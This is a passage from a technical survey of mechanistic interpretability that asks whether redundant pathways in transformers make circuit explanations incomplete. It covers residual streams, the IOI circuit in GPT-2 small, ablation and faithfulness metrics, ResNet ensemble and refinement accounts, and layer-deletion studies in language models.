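# Redundant pathways in transformers and whether circuit explanations are complete

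## Residual connections, circuits and the argument from redundancy

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. In language models, much of this work is a search for circuits, which are small parts of a network said to produce one particular behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name or refusing a dangerous request. Researchers usually find the circuit for a behaviour by disabling parts of the model and seeing which of these changes impair it.

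Transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, complicate this search. Researchers can often disable a part that seemed important without losing most of the behaviour, because other parts were already doing the same job or compensate for the loss. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu point out in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) that the experiment then underestimates the disabled part's importance. If the search misses parts that contribute to the behaviour, the circuit is an incomplete explanation, and anyone who relies on it to judge safety has less evidence than they think. How far this worry is justified depends first on how a transformer combines the outputs of its layers.

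### How a transformer layer works

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. A transformer keeps one vector, a list of numbers, for each token position. At the start this vector encodes little more than the token itself. A stack of layers then updates it, each layer in two steps. The attention step moves information between positions, so that the vector at the end of a sentence can pick up a name from the beginning. The MLP step (for multilayer perceptron, a small network of neurons) works on each position separately. With h for the vector, the update that Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, give for the Llama and Qwen models comes to this:

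h after attention = h + Attention(Norm(h))

h after the MLP = h after attention + MLP(Norm(h after attention))

"Norm" rescales the vector to a standard size before the attention or MLP step uses it. Each layer adds its attention output and MLP output to the old state to produce the next one, so it corrects the vector rather than replacing it. The residual connection carries an unchanged copy of the vector past the layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the stream into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a fixed function converts the logits into probabilities.

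The final state is the starting vector plus the outputs of every attention and MLP step. The tenth layer likewise receives the starting vector plus the outputs of the first nine layers, so the first layer's contribution reaches it as directly as the ninth's. Elhage and colleagues describe these connections using virtual weights. They multiply the matrix with which an early layer writes to the residual stream by the matrix with which a later layer reads from it, and the product gives the strength of the connection between the two, however many layers lie in between. Deleting a layer removes its output from the sum and changes what later layers would have computed from it, but the rest of the sum still reaches them. In a network without residual connections, the outputs of earlier layers would have no path around the deleted layer.

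A component that adds its output to the residual stream can influence later components, but it doesn't always do so. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, and each component picks up only what its input weights respond to. Two components can write to separate parts of the stream and never interact. Information stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it by adding its negative.

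An attention step adds together the outputs of several attention heads, which run in parallel and each have their own weights. A head computes how much to draw from each earlier position (researchers say that it "attends" to a position) and adds what it draws to the stream at the current position. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the circuit literature, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Researchers number heads by layer and then by index within the layer, both starting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

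### Graphs and circuits

Since every input is a sum of earlier outputs, the whole model can be drawn as a computational graph whose nodes are components. Under the rule in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a component f that takes the sum a + b as its input has one edge from a and another from b. Each edge is one component's contribution to the input of another. In GPT-2 small, each head receives edges from every component in earlier layers, each MLP block receives those plus edges from the heads in its own layer, and the output receives edges from everything. With the starting vector as another node, the graph has 11,611 edges, or 32,491 if each head's three inputs (query, key and value) are counted separately.

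A circuit is a subset of these nodes or edges. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) names the two usual tests for a circuit. Removing it should damage the behaviour (necessity), and the circuit by itself should reproduce the behaviour (sufficiency).

Neither test settles what should count as a node, and the choice affects the results. The models in Li and Subramani's study have between 234 and 1,188 components if one counts whole heads and MLP blocks, and between about 229,000 and 350,000 if one counts single MLP neurons. With whole heads and blocks, most of a circuit recurs from one example of a task to the next, but removing another task's circuit hurts performance about as much as removing the task's own. Neuron circuits are far more specific to their task, but hardly any of their neurons recur across examples. So we can find that a circuit is necessary for a task and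 still learn rather little about the task from it.

### The IOI task and three ways to switch a part off

The most studied circuit in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). It performs indirect object identification (IOI), such as completing "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The test sentences come from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. The researchers score the model by subtracting the logit of the wrong name from the logit of the right one. This logit difference averages 3.56 for GPT-2 small, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the right name. The model ranks the right name higher in 99.3% of cases.

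To find out which components matter, researchers have to switch some of them off, which they call ablation. They must replace the missing output with something, and three choices are common. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over a reference set of inputs, and resample ablation uses the component's output on one other input, typically a sentence with the same structure but different names.

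The choice between zero and mean ablation affects which of a head's contributions are removed. Suppose a head signals both that a name should come next and that the name is "Mary". Zero ablation removes both signals. Mean ablation over sentences with three unrelated names removes only the second, since every sentence in the reference set also calls for a name. Wang and colleagues chose mean ablation over such a set. They argued that zero is an arbitrary value, that later components may rely on the usual average as a kind of constant, and that zero ablation gave noisy results in practice. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. A researcher who wants the circuit to include the mechanism for deciding that a name comes next should use zero ablation, while one who takes that decision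 as given should use mean ablation.

One can also ablate a node or an edge. Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes only what one of them receives.

### The circuit for IOI

Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the model's output. They took a head's output from a run on a sentence with three unrelated names, inserted it into the normal run along one chosen route only, and measured how far the logit difference moved. They first added the heads whose output moved it a lot when sent directly to the logits. They then looked for earlier heads that fed those heads, and repeated this for each earlier set of heads. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

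| Class | Number of heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first "John" and record its position |
| Previous-token | 2 | Copy information about each token to the position just after it |
| Induction | 4 | Use that copy to signal, by another route, that "John" has occurred before |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
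| Name-mover | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name-mover | 2 | Push against the name they attend to |
| Backup name-mover | 8 | Take over the copying if the name movers are gone |

The algorithm lists the names, removes the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. At the second "John", the duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. At the final token, the S-inhibition heads (S for subject) attend to the second "John" and pass this information on in a form that lowers the name movers' attention to "John". The name movers then give "Mary" 59% of their attention on average and copy that name. They also copy names more generally. When Wang and colleagues passed a name through a name mover's weights, the same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with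 less than 20% for an average head.

There is good causal evidence for the middle step of this explanation. The researchers replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which the position of the repeated name was reversed, and the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model preferred "John". Reversing the identity of the repeated name as well brought it to −3.16. A circuit that allows predictions like these captures something real about the model, even if it is incomplete.

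The 26-head circuit is incomplete because it includes only attention heads, and all the MLP blocks stayed switched on throughout the main experiments. In a side experiment, Wang and colleagues ablated the MLP blocks one at a time, and the model still performed well in every case except the first layer. When they ablated all the later blocks together, the model could no longer do the task, even though the individual ablations had suggested that none of those blocks mattered.

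### Faithfulness

To check the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues ablated the attention heads outside it and let the rest run. Faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that survives:

faithfulness = logit difference of the circuit alone ÷ logit difference of the full model

The circuit scored 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, which gives a faithfulness of 87%. People usually cite this figure for the IOI circuit, but it is sensitive to how the circuit is tested. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit fixed and varied the test. The score rose substantially when they ablated edges instead of nodes. It fell when they used resample ablation instead of mean ablation, and also when they ablated heads at every token position, whereas the original test had spared the positions where the circuit uses them. Some combinations put the circuit above 100%, meaning that it favoured the right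 name more strongly than the full model does.

Even the order of the arithmetic affects the score. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences before taking the ratio; taking the ratio for each sentence and then averaging gives substantially higher figures. Scores for individual sentences also vary widely, with the middle half spanning as much as 50 percentage points. The 87% therefore depends on how the circuit was tested as well as on the circuit itself.

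A faithful circuit is sufficient, meaning that its heads can perform most of the task when the other heads are ablated. But the other heads may still contribute when they are running, so Wang and colleagues added a separate test of completeness, which their circuit did not fully pass.

### The argument

The worry about redundancy can be stated more exactly in terms of paths. A path here is one route from input to output, defined by which layers it passes through and which it skips.

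1. Transformers tolerate the deletion and reordering of layers.
2. So many weakly dependent paths carry their behaviours.
3. Methods that look for parts whose removal hurts will miss parts that others can replace.
4. An explanation that misses those parts is incomplete.
5. Safety claims that rest on such explanations are therefore unsupported.

Solid experimental evidence shows that transformers can tolerate the loss of a layer. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones, and the models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy, though tampering with the first layer was catastrophic. They propose that training forms ensembles of shallow sub-networks inside the model, an idea taken from a study of image classifiers, *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and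 Belongie, 2016). But a model could also survive the loss of a layer because each layer makes only a small correction in one long chain, with no parallel paths doing the same job.

The step from weakly dependent paths (2) to missed parts (3) draws a conclusion about one behaviour from a claim about the whole network. A model that loses little performance on ordinary text when a typical layer is removed might still depend on a few irreplaceable heads for a narrow task like IOI, in which case a search by removal would find them.

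Whether missed parts make an explanation incomplete (the step from 3 to 4) depends on what the explanation is for. A spare part that contributes nothing while the model runs normally arguably does not belong in an account of how the model normally runs. How many of the missed parts are idle is disputed. Ahmad and colleagues argue that much apparent compensation already happens in the intact model, and Chen and colleagues argue that several nearly separate circuits can support the same task in normal operation.

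How complete a circuit explanation must be depends on the safety claim it supports. Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, hopes that looking inside models might make it possible to "systematically block all jailbreaks", the prompts that get a model past its refusals. That would seem to require knowing every route to the unwanted behaviour. But a circuit with large gaps could still be good evidence that one component helps to produce refusals.

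## What it means to call a residual network an ensemble of paths

Veit and colleagues developed the idea of weakly dependent paths by studying ResNets, the image classifiers that popularized residual connections. A ResNet is a stack of blocks that each add their output to the current state, as a transformer's attention and MLP steps do, so the same algebra applies to language models, though the experimental results may not.

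### The unraveled view

Take three blocks with functions f1, f2 and f3, and call the input y0. Each block adds its output to what it received:

y1 = y0 + f1(y0)

y2 = y1 + f2(y1)

y3 = y2 + f3(y2)

Substituting the line for y1 into the line for y2, and the result into the line for y3, gives

y2 = y0 + f1(y0) + f2(y0 + f1(y0))

y3 = y0 + f1(y0) + f2(y0 + f1(y0)) + f3(y2)

In the last term, y2 stands for the whole sum in the line above it, so the third block receives the input plus the outputs of the first two blocks.

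Veit and colleagues call this the unraveled view. At every block, the data can go through the function or around it, so three blocks allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths. One path skips every block, three go through one block, three go through two, and one goes through all three.

A network with n blocks has 2^n paths, and "n choose k" of them go through exactly k blocks. Path lengths therefore follow the same bell-shaped distribution as the number of heads in n coin tosses. In a network of 54 blocks, the average path goes through 27 blocks, and more than 95% of paths go through 19 to 35.

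Deleting a block while keeping its residual connection removes every path through that block, which is half of them. Each further deletion halves what is left. Long paths suffer most, because a long path is more likely to need the missing block. After d deletions, the surviving share of the paths of length x is

(n − d choose x) ÷ (n choose x)

One deletion from 54 blocks leaves 91% of the five-block paths intact, but only half of the 27-block ones.

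### The lesion study

Veit and colleagues trained a 110-layer ResNet, which has 54 blocks, to sort the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. For comparison, they trained a 15-layer VGG network, an older design with no residual connections and so only one path. They then deleted parts of the trained networks without retraining. Deleting any one layer of VGG reduced its accuracy to chance. Deleting a block of the ResNet usually made no noticeable difference, though the error rose modestly when the block was one of the few that shrink the image representation. A 200-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, gave similar results.

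Deleting several random blocks at once raised the error smoothly, to around 20% after ten deletions. This was far below the 90% error of guessing, but roughly triple the intact network's error of about 6%. At twenty deletions, performance dropped severely. In another experiment, swapping random pairs of blocks also raised the error smoothly as the disorder increased.

An ensemble is ordinarily a group of models whose predictions are averaged. It too loses accuracy gradually as members are removed, which is why Veit and colleagues called the paths ensemble-like. They add that residual networks are not strict ensembles.

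The paper's figure of roughly 10^-6 for the share of paths left after ten deletions is a mistake. Each deletion halves the number of paths, so ten deletions leave 2^44 of the original 2^54, or about one in a thousand. Twenty deletions would leave about one in a million, but the network was already failing by then.

Veit and colleagues also studied which paths matter for training. A network learns from gradients, which measure how its error would respond to small changes inside it. They ran images forward through the whole network and then sent the gradient back along one randomly chosen path at a time, taking 1,000 measurements for each path length. The gradient shrank roughly exponentially with the number of blocks on the path. Very short paths carry strong gradients but are rare, while the far more common long paths carry almost none. The researchers multiplied the gradient strength at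 each path length by the frequency of that length and found that nearly all of the gradient comes from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths.

To check this, they trained a new network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active in each batch of images, which kept the paths short. Its error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for ordinary training, and the difference was not statistically significant. In their view, this also explains why the network tolerates deletions, since these mostly remove long paths that it hardly needs. The path counts only partly support this explanation, because by the formula above, ten deletions remove 98.5% of the 17-block paths but also about two-thirds of the five-block ones.

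### Why the output is not a sum of paths

The formula for y3 in a three-block network has four terms: the network's input and the outputs of the three blocks. The last term applies f3 to a sum. Dividing y3 into eight contributions, one per path, would require f3(a + b) to equal f3(a) + f3(b), which is true only if f3 is linear. The blocks of real networks are not linear, so their outputs can't be divided this way.

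Two blocks are enough to show the difference. Let the input be 1, let f1(y) = −2y, and let f2(y) = max(y, 0), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Block 1 outputs −2, which brings the state to −1. Block 2 receives −1 and outputs 0, so the network's answer is −1. Following the four paths separately gives something else:

- around both blocks: 1
- through block 1 only: f1(1) = −2
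- through block 2 only: f2(1) = 1
- through both blocks: f2(f1(1)) = f2(−2) = 0

These add up to 0. The separate paths feed block 2 the values 1 and −2, but in the actual network block 2 receives only their sum, −1.

Path values also give wrong predictions about deletion. Deleting block 2 leaves the output at −1, even though the two paths through it total 1, which predicts a drop of 1. Deleting block 1 raises the output from −1 to 2, because block 2 then receives 1 and outputs 1. So a block can be inactive in the intact network and become active when another block is deleted.

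*The residual expansion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposed analysing transformers as a sum of paths through attention and MLP steps. A commenter pointed out that an MLP's output on a sum is not generally the sum of its outputs on each term, and the post's author added a note that the mathematics was wrong.

Adding up paths does work in some special cases. If every block is linear, the output is exactly the sum of 2^n path terms. Elhage and colleagues found a related case in a transformer with a single attention layer, no MLPs and no normalisation. Its output is the sum of a direct path from the input token to the logits and one path through each head. They could study each term separately only because they had removed those components.

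Gradients also split exactly into a sum over paths, even in nonlinear networks. By the chain rule, the effect of a tiny change in the input is a product with one factor per block, and each factor is the identity plus that block's derivative. *Transforming Rank* (2026) expands this product into 2^L path terms for L blocks and groups them by the number of blocks crossed. The gradient measurements in the lesion study therefore correspond to actual terms in the sum. But each block's derivative depends on the block's input in the forward pass, which every earlier block helped produce, so the gradient along a path still depends on blocks that the path skips.

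### The Residual Expansion Theorem

Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, derived an expansion that does hold for nonlinear blocks. They multiply each block's output by a number λ, so that block i turns a state z into z + λF_i(z). For a stack of n blocks with input z, their Residual Expansion Theorem gives

output = z + λ Σ_i F_i(z) + λ² Σ_(i<j) F_j′(z) F_i(z) + terms of order λ³ and above

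Here F_j′(z) is the derivative of block j at the original input, which measures how the block's output responds to a small change in its input. In a network with two blocks, block 2 receives z + λF_1(z), and for small λ its output is close to F_2(z) + λF_2′(z)F_1(z). The two-block formula follows from this approximation, and the proof extends it to more blocks by adding them one at a time.

The term in λ is a sum of n small models, each using one block as if it were the only one. The term in λ² has one entry for every pair of blocks, describing how the earlier block's output slightly changes the later block's output. This differs from the path through both blocks, F_j(F_i(z)), that the unraveled view might suggest.

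In the example with f1 and f2, the derivative of f2 at the input is 1, so the expansion up to λ² is 1 − λ − 2λ². We can compare it with the network's true output and with the sum of separate paths, for small updates and for full-sized ones:

| | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Network output | 0.88 | −1 |
| Sum of the four separate paths | 0.90 | 0 |
| Expansion up to λ² | 0.88 | −2 |

With small updates, the theorem's formula is right and the path sum is slightly off. With full-sized updates, both are off by 1, in opposite directions. The theorem's formula fails there because block 1 pushes the state below zero, where f2 behaves quite differently than it does at 1.

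Dherin and Munn say their formula verifies the ensemble view, and for small λ it does show that a residual network is close to its input plus a sum of one-block models. They concede that the analogy "is not exact", since the paths share parameters. The theorem does not guarantee this approximation for an ordinary network, where λ is 1 and the remainder may be large. It also assumes that the output is a linear function of the final state plus a constant, but transformers usually normalise that state again before computing the output.

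Dherin and Munn's experiments suggest that good networks use more than the first-order terms. Setting λ to 1/n turns the sum of one-block models into an average and let them train networks of 1,000 layers without any normalisation. But those networks reached only 81.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 86.8% for the larger factor 1/√n and 88.3% for full-sized updates with normalisation. They suspect that 1/n suppresses the higher-order terms too much.

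Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do ResNets Route?*, tested more directly whether trained networks make small updates. They took two standard image classifiers, ResNet-18 with 8 blocks and ResNet-34 with 16, and ran them with every possible combination of blocks switched off. From the outputs they computed an interaction for each set of blocks, meaning what the set contributes jointly beyond the contributions of all its smaller subsets. In the two-block example, the output is 1 with both blocks off, −1 with only block 1 on, 2 with only block 2 on, and −1 with both on. Block 1 therefore contributes −2 and block 2 contributes 1. Their interaction is the output with both on minus the sum of the output with both off and these two contributions, which is −1 − (1 − 2 + 1) = −1.

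Interactions are defined so that they add up to the network's output, and in a linear network they equal the path terms, so they are a natural replacement for path contributions in a nonlinear network. Yan and colleagues proved that, for smooth blocks, an interaction among k blocks shrinks at least as fast as λ^k, so interactions among very few blocks should dominate in a network with small updates. In ResNet-18, which has 8 blocks, interactions among five blocks were strongest. In ResNet-34, which has 16, interactions among ten were strongest. Interactions among up to three blocks made up only about 14% of the squared total in ResNet-18.

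These numbers probably overstate how entangled the intact network is. A five-block interaction adds and subtracts the outputs of 32 networks with blocks removed, many of which can hardly classify anything, and large interactions can cancel one another. But a simpler test also suggests that the blocks are entangled. Scaling every update in ResNet-18 to 95% of its size changed the top prediction for 6% of images, and scaling to 80% changed it for 27%. Networks with more blocks may make smaller updates, so the expansion could describe them better.

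### Jet expansions

*Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) splits a network into paths in another way and keeps track of the error. A jet is a Taylor polynomial treated as a function. It approximates a block near a chosen point, its centre, and at order zero it is the block's value there. In the two-block network, the term f2(y0 + f1(y0)) is hard to split because it mixes two sources of input. The method replaces this term with a weighted mixture of two jets, one centred on y0 and the other on f1(y0), with weights that add up to 1. The first jet belongs to the path through block 2 only, and the second to the path through both blocks. The difference between the original term and the mixture is kept as a remainder. Repeating the step at each later block, and at the final conversion to logits, yields 2^n paths and a remainder that together equal the original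 output exactly.

The split is not unique. In the example, block 2 outputs 0, while the order-zero jets at the two centres are f2(1) = 1 and f2(−2) = 0. With equal weights, the path through only block 2 contributes ½ and the remainder is −½. With all the weight on the centre at −2, both the path's contribution and the remainder are 0. One can choose weights that minimise the remainder, but the credit each path receives still depends on that choice. Chen, Xu and colleagues accordingly present jet expansions as ways of rewriting a computation, not approximations to it, and warn that the remainder need not vanish at higher orders.

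The rewriting can still suggest what components do. In Llama-2-7B, jet paths through two different MLP blocks both promoted the ending "-ing". In OLMo-7B, the method identified attention heads that seemed to handle particular phrases, and ablating them always lowered the relevant logit. The drop was 0.157 for a head associated with mathematical notation but only 0.0001 for one associated with "into account". The researchers think such small effects may arise because several components produce the same output, or because the analysis covered only some of the relevant paths.

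### Ensembles, refinement and redundancy

The members of an ordinary ensemble are separate models, so removing one leaves the others' outputs unchanged. Paths through a residual network aren't independent in this way. In the lesion study, 2^54 paths shared the weights of 54 blocks, and deleting one block changed the input to every block after it. The number of paths is therefore a poor guide to how many independent estimates a network makes.

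Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, propose a rival to the ensemble account, in which successive blocks refine a single estimate. The first block of a group produces a rough version of some features, and the later blocks improve it without changing what the features represent. If one of the later blocks is removed, the next block receives a slightly noisier version of its usual input and can still refine it nearly as well. Swapping blocks also does little harm, because they all take in and produce the same kind of representation. The refinement account thus predicts the results of the lesion study about as well as the ensemble account does.

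Redundancy is the further claim that two or more parts can do the same job. Neither refinement nor smooth degradation implies it. If a hundred blocks each supply a different 1% of the answer, deleting them one by one lowers performance smoothly, even though no block duplicates another. Redundancy does not imply smooth degradation either. If a network contains two copies of one mechanism, deleting one has no effect, but deleting both ruins performance.

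Smooth degradation rules out a chain in which every layer builds a new representation that the next layer needs, as in VGG. We can't tell from it whether the surviving blocks are averaging, refining or duplicating, and the same is true of layer deletion in language models. The curves also average over thousands of inputs, so overall error could rise smoothly even if each deletion completely ruined classification for a different few per cent of the images. Someone who studies a single behaviour needs to know whether this happened.

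Greff and colleagues measured how far each block's features were from their final values in a 50-layer ResNet. In three of its four groups of blocks, the average error was close to zero and the spread of the errors shrank from block to block. This fits refinement but is only weak evidence for it. If the last block's output is used as the final value, a series of unrelated random steps would also get closer to its endpoint.

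*Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues, 2017) provides a sharper test. If a block's update F(h) is small, it changes the loss by approximately the dot product of F(h) and the gradient of the loss with respect to the state h, so an update that refines the answer should point against the gradient. In four image networks, the updates of all blocks did so on average, most clearly in the later blocks. But in two of the networks, the first few blocks changed the state drastically, and deleting them was catastrophic for performance. Jastrzębski and colleagues conclude that early blocks tend to build new representations and later ones tend to refine them. They also found that a late block barely changed overall accuracy but corrected many of the images that the network had narrowly gotten wrong.

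*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) calls averaging the likely explanation for how language models use depth, though it cannot exclude others. If each layer makes its own noisy attempt at the same transformation and the errors are independent, the part of the loss that depends on depth should fall in proportion to 1/depth. If the layers instead follow a smooth trajectory in small steps, it should fall much faster, as 1/depth³, once training has converged. In data from about 200 of DeepMind's Chinchilla models, it fell as depth to the power −1.2 ± 0.3. The updates of neighbouring layers in the Pythia models were also only weakly correlated. This is evidence against a smooth trajectory, but weaker evidence against refinement in general, because successive corrections can change direction.

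This ensemble is made up of dozens of layers, rather than the astronomically many paths of the unraveled view. The layers don't all need to do the same job. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". They corrupted the landmark's name and then restored the model's internal state at one place at a time. Two groups of layers stood out, an earlier one that seems to retrieve facts about the Space Needle and a later one that extracts the city. The knowledge appeared to be spread over several layers within each group.

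That arrangement would be compatible with circuits. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of transformers that work on tables of data, likewise treats specialised circuits and iterative refinement as "non-competing" hypotheses. A circuit for the Seattle answer could correctly describe both stages and their order while naming only some of the layers that carry out each stage.

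## What deleting and reordering layers shows about language models

Deleting a transformer layer means zero-ablating all its attention heads and its MLP block at once. Researchers have deleted layers from many language models, and have also run the layers out of order. The results support the first premise of the argument from redundancy for the average token of ordinary text, but much less well for particular abilities, which are what circuits explain.

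### Single layers, long runs and changes of order

Lad and colleagues tested four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models, with 12 to 48 layers, on a million tokens of varied text. After a typical layer deletion or swap, the altered model's top prediction matched the intact model's at 72–95% of positions.

Swapping two neighbouring layers did less damage than deleting one, which suggests that some of their operations work in either order. Without the first layer, the models spread their probability over a huge number of tokens. Lad and colleagues regard that layer as an extension of the input encoding, which every later layer needs. The GPT-2 models were more robust than the Pythia models. One suspected reason is that OpenAI trained GPT-2 with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that the model learns not to rely on any one of them. Another is that deleting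 a GPT-2 layer removes fewer parameters.

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, altered whole stretches of middle layers, mostly in the 32-layer Llama2-7B. They did not retrain the model, and they measured its performance on tests of science, common sense, mathematics and word prediction. This is how the treatments compared:

| Damage | Treatment of the middle layers |
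|---|---|
| Least | Run them side by side on the same input, average the results, and feed the average back in, three times in all |
| ↓ | Run them in random order |
| ↓ | Run them in reverse order |
| ↓ | Run them side by side once |
| ↓ | Skip them |
| Most | Replace each of them with a copy of the central layer |

Replacing all the middle layers with copies of one of them did more harm than it should have if the layers were duplicates. Sun and colleagues conclude that the layers represent information in the same way but perform different functions. The test is somewhat unfair, since adding nearly the same update a dozen times may push the residual stream far outside its normal range. But running the middle layers in the wrong order worked better than removing them, so they evidently contribute something that the remaining layers don't.

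Order mattered most for the science questions and for GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. Running layers side by side caused a gradual decline on every test except GSM8K, where performance fell abruptly. Sun and colleagues suggest that solving such problems requires the model to carry out some steps in sequence within a single pass.

Robustness to local changes also doesn't extend to larger ones. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025), swapping single layers hardly affected ordinary models, but swapping blocks of eight middle layers lowered their accuracy to chance. Models that had gained layers during training were less affected. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) reports a similar contrast for LLaDA-8B, which generates text by filling in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right.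 With eight layers skipped, the model kept 94% of its GSM8K accuracy if the selection method avoided neighbouring layers, and 40% if it allowed them. Spacing alone was not enough, because skipping layers at regular intervals or at random also lowered accuracy a lot.

When a layer is deleted, the neighbouring layers seem to help the model keep functioning. This could be because they do similar work to the deleted layer, or because they correct the slightly unusual state that the deletion leaves behind.

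### How much the layers depend on one another

To find out which layers use the results of which others, Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B, an 80-layer model, while it processed ten GSM8K problems. For every later layer they computed

relative change = size of (new output − old output) ÷ size of old output

and took the largest value over all tokens and problems, so that even an occasional dependence would show up. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model substantially changed what later layers did. Skipping one in the second half changed it little, yet it affected the model's prediction about as much.

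Csordás and colleagues then skipped layers only at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping most layers in the second half of the model had hardly any effect. They also applied the output matrix to the residual stream partway through the model, a technique called the logit lens, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. These early predictions began to approach the final one at about the depth where the layers stopped influencing each other. The late layers apparently each make their own correction to the prediction for the current token.

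This is the best evidence that language models have the weakly dependent paths described in the second premise. It resembles the case in which a network's output is nearly a sum of one-block models. But independent layers aren't necessarily redundant, since each may make a correction that no other layer makes.

The division into two halves is common but not universal. In Qwen 3 32B, the early layers seem to work independently, and the model starts combining their results across tokens only around layer 40, mostly in a single layer. In *From Words to Amino Acids*, Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) found the usual pattern of weakly connected late layers in most of the seven families of protein models they studied, but in ESM3, one of the seven, the weakest effects came mainly from the earliest layers.

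In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) found no sign that harder problems make models use their late layers for more than polishing predictions. They looked for the depth at which layers stop erasing what is in the residual stream and start strengthening it. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, which range from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this happened between 69% and 75% of the way through on GSM8K. It happened no later on competition mathematics, or in models trained to write out long chains of reasoning. The models with this training seem to reason better by producing more tokens, without using more of their layers for each token.

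Such measurements are rough. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the change from erasing to strengthening came at layer 46 of 64, but two logit-lens measures put the effective depth at layers 58 and 60. For one small reasoning model, a logit-lens measure gave layer 20 on common-sense questions, layer 24 on competition problems and layer 1 on GSM8K. Hu and colleagues call the measures somewhat unstable.

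The studies by Csordás and Hu also averaged over all the tokens of an answer. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) instead used questions with one-token answers. The researchers gave each model a short family story and a sentence to complete. In one story, Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth, and the model had to complete "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". Each story contained a chain of two to ten relationships. In several of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, answers began to emerge several layers earlier for shorter chains than for longer ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference, while models that the researchers trained further on the task showed clearer signs of using depth adaptively. Averaging over many tokens could therefore have hidden some step-by-step computation in the studies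 by Csordás and Hu.

### Weak layers and averaging layers

A model might tolerate the deletion of a layer because that layer was doing very little. In the usual design, the residual stream grows as layers add to it, so an update of the same size has less effect in later layers. In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) trained otherwise identical models with 12, 16, 24 and 32 layers. They replaced each layer with its best linear approximation and counted the layer as effective if this raised the model's loss by more than 10%. All 12 layers of the shallowest model passed, but only 18 of the 32 in the deepest did. (The paper also says the effective share fell from 0.75 to 0.53, which doesn't match these counts but also shows a decline with depth.) A layer that fails this test may still be useful, since it could be performing a useful linear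 operation.

Layers were more effective in models trained with stronger weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero, and in mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their parameters for each token. The number of layers a model can spare therefore depends on its training and design. If a layer hardly changes the residual stream, the model can lose it without other components having to compensate.

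Liu and colleagues favour the averaging explanation, in which the errors of similar layers partly cancel. Their evidence is the relation between loss and depth, and how the residual stream changes direction across layers. In Pythia-410M, the middle layers turned the stream by similarly small angles for 99.6% of tokens. Most of the exceptions they checked were the first tokens of documents. In deeper Pythia models, each layer turned the stream by a smaller angle, roughly proportional to 1/depth.

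Liu and colleagues reproduced this pattern in small residual networks trained to imitate a 128-layer network. When the larger network's layers had unrelated random weights, the small networks' loss fell as 1/depth, and their internal updates looked like those of the language models. When the larger network's layers all had the same weights, the loss eventually fell much faster. These results make averaging plausible, but they describe layers statistically, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell what any individual layer does. If averaging happens only within groups of layers, as their Space Needle example suggests, deleting one layer from a group would be fairly harmless, but deleting the whole group would remove its function.

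If a deleted layer was merely weak, a circuit that omits it loses little. But if it was one of several layers doing the same job, a search that removes them one at a time could miss all of them.

### Deletions that destroy one ability

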